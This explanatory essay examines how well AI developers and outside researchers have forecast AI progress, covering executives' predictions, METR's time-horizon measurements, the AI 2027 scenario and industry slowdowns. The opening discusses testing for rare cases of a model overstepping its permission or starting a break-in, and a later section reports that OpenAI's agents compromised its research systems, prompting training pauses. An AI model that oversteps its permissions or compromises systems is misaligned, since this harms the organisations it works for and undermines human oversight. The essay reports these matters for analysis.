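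Rare behaviour is also hard to predict. If a model oversteps its permission once in 10,000 tasks, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it happen. Over a million tasks after release, it would happen about a hundred times on average. If smaller models misbehave even less often, the developer would need far more tests to measure a rate to plot on the curve.

van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints could eventually help with safety tests too. On a task that takes many steps, the tester could replay the first part of a successful attempt and let the model continue from there. They have not yet tried this on safety tests. Even if it works, it would mainly show whether a model is able to complete a break-in that someone else has begun, and OpenAI also needs to know whether the model would begin one without being asked.

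## How well have AI developers forecast their own field?

A scaling law helps a developer predict how one planned model will score. Investors and governments usually want to know when AI will be able to do a certain kind of work, and the answer also depends on money, competitors and ideas nobody has had yet. AI developers often answer such questions, and some give a date and a claim definite enough to check.

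### Radiologists, programmers and interns

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 hospitals were still hiring radiologists, and Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, so a program could beat them at reading scans without being able to do their job.

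On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he expected AI to be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The first deadline fell in September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant, and Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's. On that reading he was wrong, because AI's share of code in most businesses was only about 20 to 40 per cent in January 2026, up from almost nothing three years earlier, according to Fortune (2026). The magazine judged the forecast largely true of Anthropic itself because Claude had written nearly all of one product, Claude Cowork, but one product is weak evidence about a whole company. About seven months after the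 forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim for Anthropic alone and doubted that the company had reached 90 per cent.

In the same talk, Amodei said that Anthropic might reach level 3 on its own safety scale that year. Level 3 covers models that could help an unskilled person make a biological or chemical weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to a new model as a precaution, without having established that the model was that dangerous. The forecast came true in about ten weeks, but Anthropic had written the scale and decided when to apply it.

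According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, publicly predicted in October 2025 that the company would have an AI assistant working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI used "intern" to mean a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

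This definition sets no minimum success rate. In the months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, estimated that agents completed 13 per cent of such tasks on their own in March and 35 per cent in October. A system that fails at about two thirds of these tasks when working alone can still meet the definition, since people direct it, but many readers would expect more from a company that says it has built a research intern.

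Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, admitted in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. Few executives make such admissions. But his expectation can be scored only if it included a date and a measure of progress.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Hinton | Neural networks beat radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | Wrong about the timing | Hinton |
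| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong for most firms, disputed for Anthropic | Journalists and outside researchers |
| March 2025 | Amodei | Anthropic may reach safety level 3 that year | Level 3 safeguards in May 2025 | Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Amodei | Models match Nobel Prize winners in many fields in two to four years | Due between 2027 and 2029 | – |
| October 2025 | Altman | AI research intern by September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |
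| October 2025 | Altman | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Not yet due | – |
| Before July 2026 | Zuckerberg | Faster progress by agents | Slower than expected | Zuckerberg |

The list is too short, and too dependent on what reporters chose to repeat, to give a success rate. The two forecasts that came true were about things the forecasters controlled, while the two that went wrong, Hinton's and the broad reading of Amodei's, were about events in other people's workplaces. Amodei was 70 or 80 per cent confident in his forecast about Nobel Prize winners, and even well-judged forecasts made with that confidence should fail 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

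Amodei also says that he and his colleagues foresaw much of the present in 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph. They extrapolated from small models and expected that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. That would be a better forecast than any in the table, but he was recalling it six years later, and people tend to remember the predictions that came true.

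### Were outsiders any better?

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts for numerical predictions. For 2026, the panel forecast that AI would score 14 per cent on a hard coding test, and AI scored 33 per cent. The comparison is not exact because the higher score was on an earlier set of problems, but the panel appears to have been too cautious, as Rémi Coulom had been about Go.

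Other outsiders have been too bold. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Early in 2026 the project graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. This self-assessment is more credible because it counts against the project's own forecast.

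If events had continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, those due 24 months after publication would have come after about 37 months (24 / 0.65), in spring 2028 instead of spring 2027. By November 2026, however, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was describing AI research at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo that month as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 "after all". Also that month, the writer Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario had overestimated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks AI could complete.

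These verdicts differ so much because they rest on different measures. The AI Futures Project averaged many quantities, Mowshowitz looked at how much AI speeds up one company's research, and Naam at tasks that employees give to agents. Much of the argument is about a single chart.

### How a time horizon works

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models and plots how long a task they can complete. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR keeps using one method as models change, so it can put many years of models on one graph. The steps are:

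1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times people doing them. The early collection ran from jobs of a few seconds to research problems on which experts had eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.
2. A model attempts the same tasks, and a computer scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that links the model's success rate to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

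One can write the curve as

success rate / failure rate = (h / t)^β

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 1. On a 3-hour task the ratio is 4, which means a success rate of 80 per cent. On a 24-hour task it is one half, or a success rate of 33 per cent. A time horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably replace a person for 12 hours. For that purpose the 80 per cent horizon, which is 3 hours in this example, is a better guide.

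Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a rise from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

### At the edge of the tasks

METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, which requires some tasks the model can usually do and some it usually can't. METR (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. METR's 95 per cent interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

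The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated in January 2026 for models since 2023, the uncertainty about this one model equals 16 months of progress. METR could say only that its next record holder, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks.

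Longer tasks are expensive to add because somebody has to do them to measure how long they take. When METR enlarged its collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and had to estimate the others. According to METR (2026), the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days with the old collection to 131 with the enlarged one, although the models had not changed. The new figure was within the old one's margin of error.

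Small differences in the doubling time matter greatly for a forecast, because

growth = 2^(days / doubling time)

Over two years, starting from the 5 hours or so that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, the forecasts are:

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in two years | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Roughly the long-run trend since 2019 | 12-fold | 58 hours |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, old tasks | 21-fold | 107 hours |
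| 131 days | Models since 2023, new tasks | 48-fold | 238 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, new tasks | 290-fold | 1,470 hours |

With a 40-hour week, the first forecast is for a task that takes about a week and a half, and the last is for one that takes about nine months. The more recent trend is based on fewer models, but a forecaster who uses the longer one may miss a real change of pace.

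*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes one forecaster's prediction of AI time horizons for the end of 2026. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave slightly under 20 hours. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours in case progress was speeding up, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. METR then estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. That was half the predicted level, with most of the year still to go.

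The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks a similar trend for hacking tasks. Extending its past trends would have underestimated two models from 2026.

### Is the trend itself sound?

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The time horizons were far less certain, because people differ in speed. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

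An error of this kind moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it would shift the date at which models reach a given level by about five months. A bias that grows with the length of the task would also distort the slope. METR might have introduced one by giving its harder tasks to stronger programmers, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

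The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether equal steps on the chart are equally hard. He compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Above that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

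By the figures above, the horizon grew faster after the easy stretch, whereas growth should have slowed if that stretch had inflated the trend. From GPT-4 to o1, mostly within the easy stretch, the horizon doubled about every 190 days. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about every 100 days. The last measurement is very uncertain, but even at the bottom of its interval, 5 hours, the doubling time would be about 145 days.

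In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks have to be scorable by a computer, involve no other people or agents, and seldom include mistakes with lasting consequences. He also considers the sample of human testers too small and too biased to support any conclusion. The robustness check partly addresses the second objection, at least for the slope, but more careful statistics can't remove the differences between the tasks and ordinary work.

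METR has begun to address that problem with longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

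### Benchmark tasks and real ones

Naam compared METR's chart with the success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for agents on tasks given by their own staff. By his calculation, agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the chart and recent benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of the gap comes from the way METR measures time. Its testers are skilled but new to the project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If that accounts for a factor of ten, a factor of three or four remains. Employees also give agents vague or impossible requests, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures to allow for this.

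He argues further that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the chart. OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check. Agents' unaided success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours between March and October, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If the typical lengths are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives:

| Success rate required | Task length in March | Task length in October |
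|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. The second row is a long extrapolation from tasks of several hours, so the numbers are only rough. Still, the same data can support a claim of rapid progress or one of near-stagnation, depending on how reliable the agent has to be. Success also depended on the kind of task, with OpenAI's agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring a training run and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

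### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Developers should forecast better than outsiders because they see new models months before anyone else, as DeepMind did before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. A METR investigation in 2026 gives some idea of how much this early access helps. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, and METR published its findings on 5 November.

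The main evidence was the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result includes three unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

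Insiders could misjudge the pace too. Anthropic has defined a threshold at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's best guess for October was a speedup of about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic may have been right in August, but if so, its models were much closer to the threshold than its statement suggested.

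Anthropic's employees had a different impression. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had answered with little thought and because individual speed is not the same as the company's speed. Suppose AI makes half of a research project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The whole project then speeds up by

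1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

An employee who sees mainly the faster half could honestly report a factor of 12 and make a very bad forecast from it.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check most of its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could help competitors. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, and he adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without the missing evidence. METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

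### Money and loose words

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was working in its offices, and investors pay more for a company whose products are improving quickly. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing for the highest time horizon, and hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres and chips in the hope that time horizons will keep rising. METR takes no money from the large AI companies, but it accepts free computing credits and needs the companies' consent for investigations like the one at Anthropic.

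A commercial incentive to advertise is not enough reason to discount every bold forecast, because the same incentive can explain opposite statements. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the weekend when OpenAI published its measurements of faster research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Such a call could reduce the company's income, though a cynic could answer that a warning about a powerful product also advertises its power. A recorded date and a measure that somebody else applies are better guides to which forecasts are wrong than the forecaster's motives.

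Few AI forecasts state exactly what they predict. When Amodei forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months, he did not specify whose code he meant, or whether he was counting all the lines written or only those that programmers keep. Fortune added to the confusion when it assessed the forecast in 2026 and gave the period as six to nine months. Two people who predict "AGI" or "superintelligence" in the same year may also be expecting different things. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz distinguishes AI that can automate all AI research from AI that can do every task on a computer. He put the chance of the first arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, which was lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate.

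### Forecasters who control the outcome

AI developers can delay the models whose release they are forecasting. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. A forecast of the release date based only on when Anthropic would be able to release a chatbot would therefore have been about six months too early.

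Training pauses interrupted OpenAI's development in the summer of 2026, and a forecaster in July could not have predicted them by extending the trend. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research systems, and it shut down part of the software it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities. Another pause followed in September.

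The "pause" may have slowed overall progress less than the word suggests. In the week after 7 August, OpenAI cut the computing power for Astra-class models by 59.2 per cent, but its researchers found other uses for the machines. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the cut and implies that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Restricting one model can therefore delay that model more than it delays the field.

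In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed. A forecaster now has to predict this argument as well as the technology. Suppose a capability has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and a 20 per cent chance if the leading companies do. If the chance of a slowdown is 30 per cent, the forecast is

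0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48

or 48 per cent. If the companies then slow down and the capability does not arrive, the forecast of 60 per cent may still have been a good one. A developer who publishes only the 48 leaves readers unable to tell whether it was the technology or the company's own plans that it misjudged.
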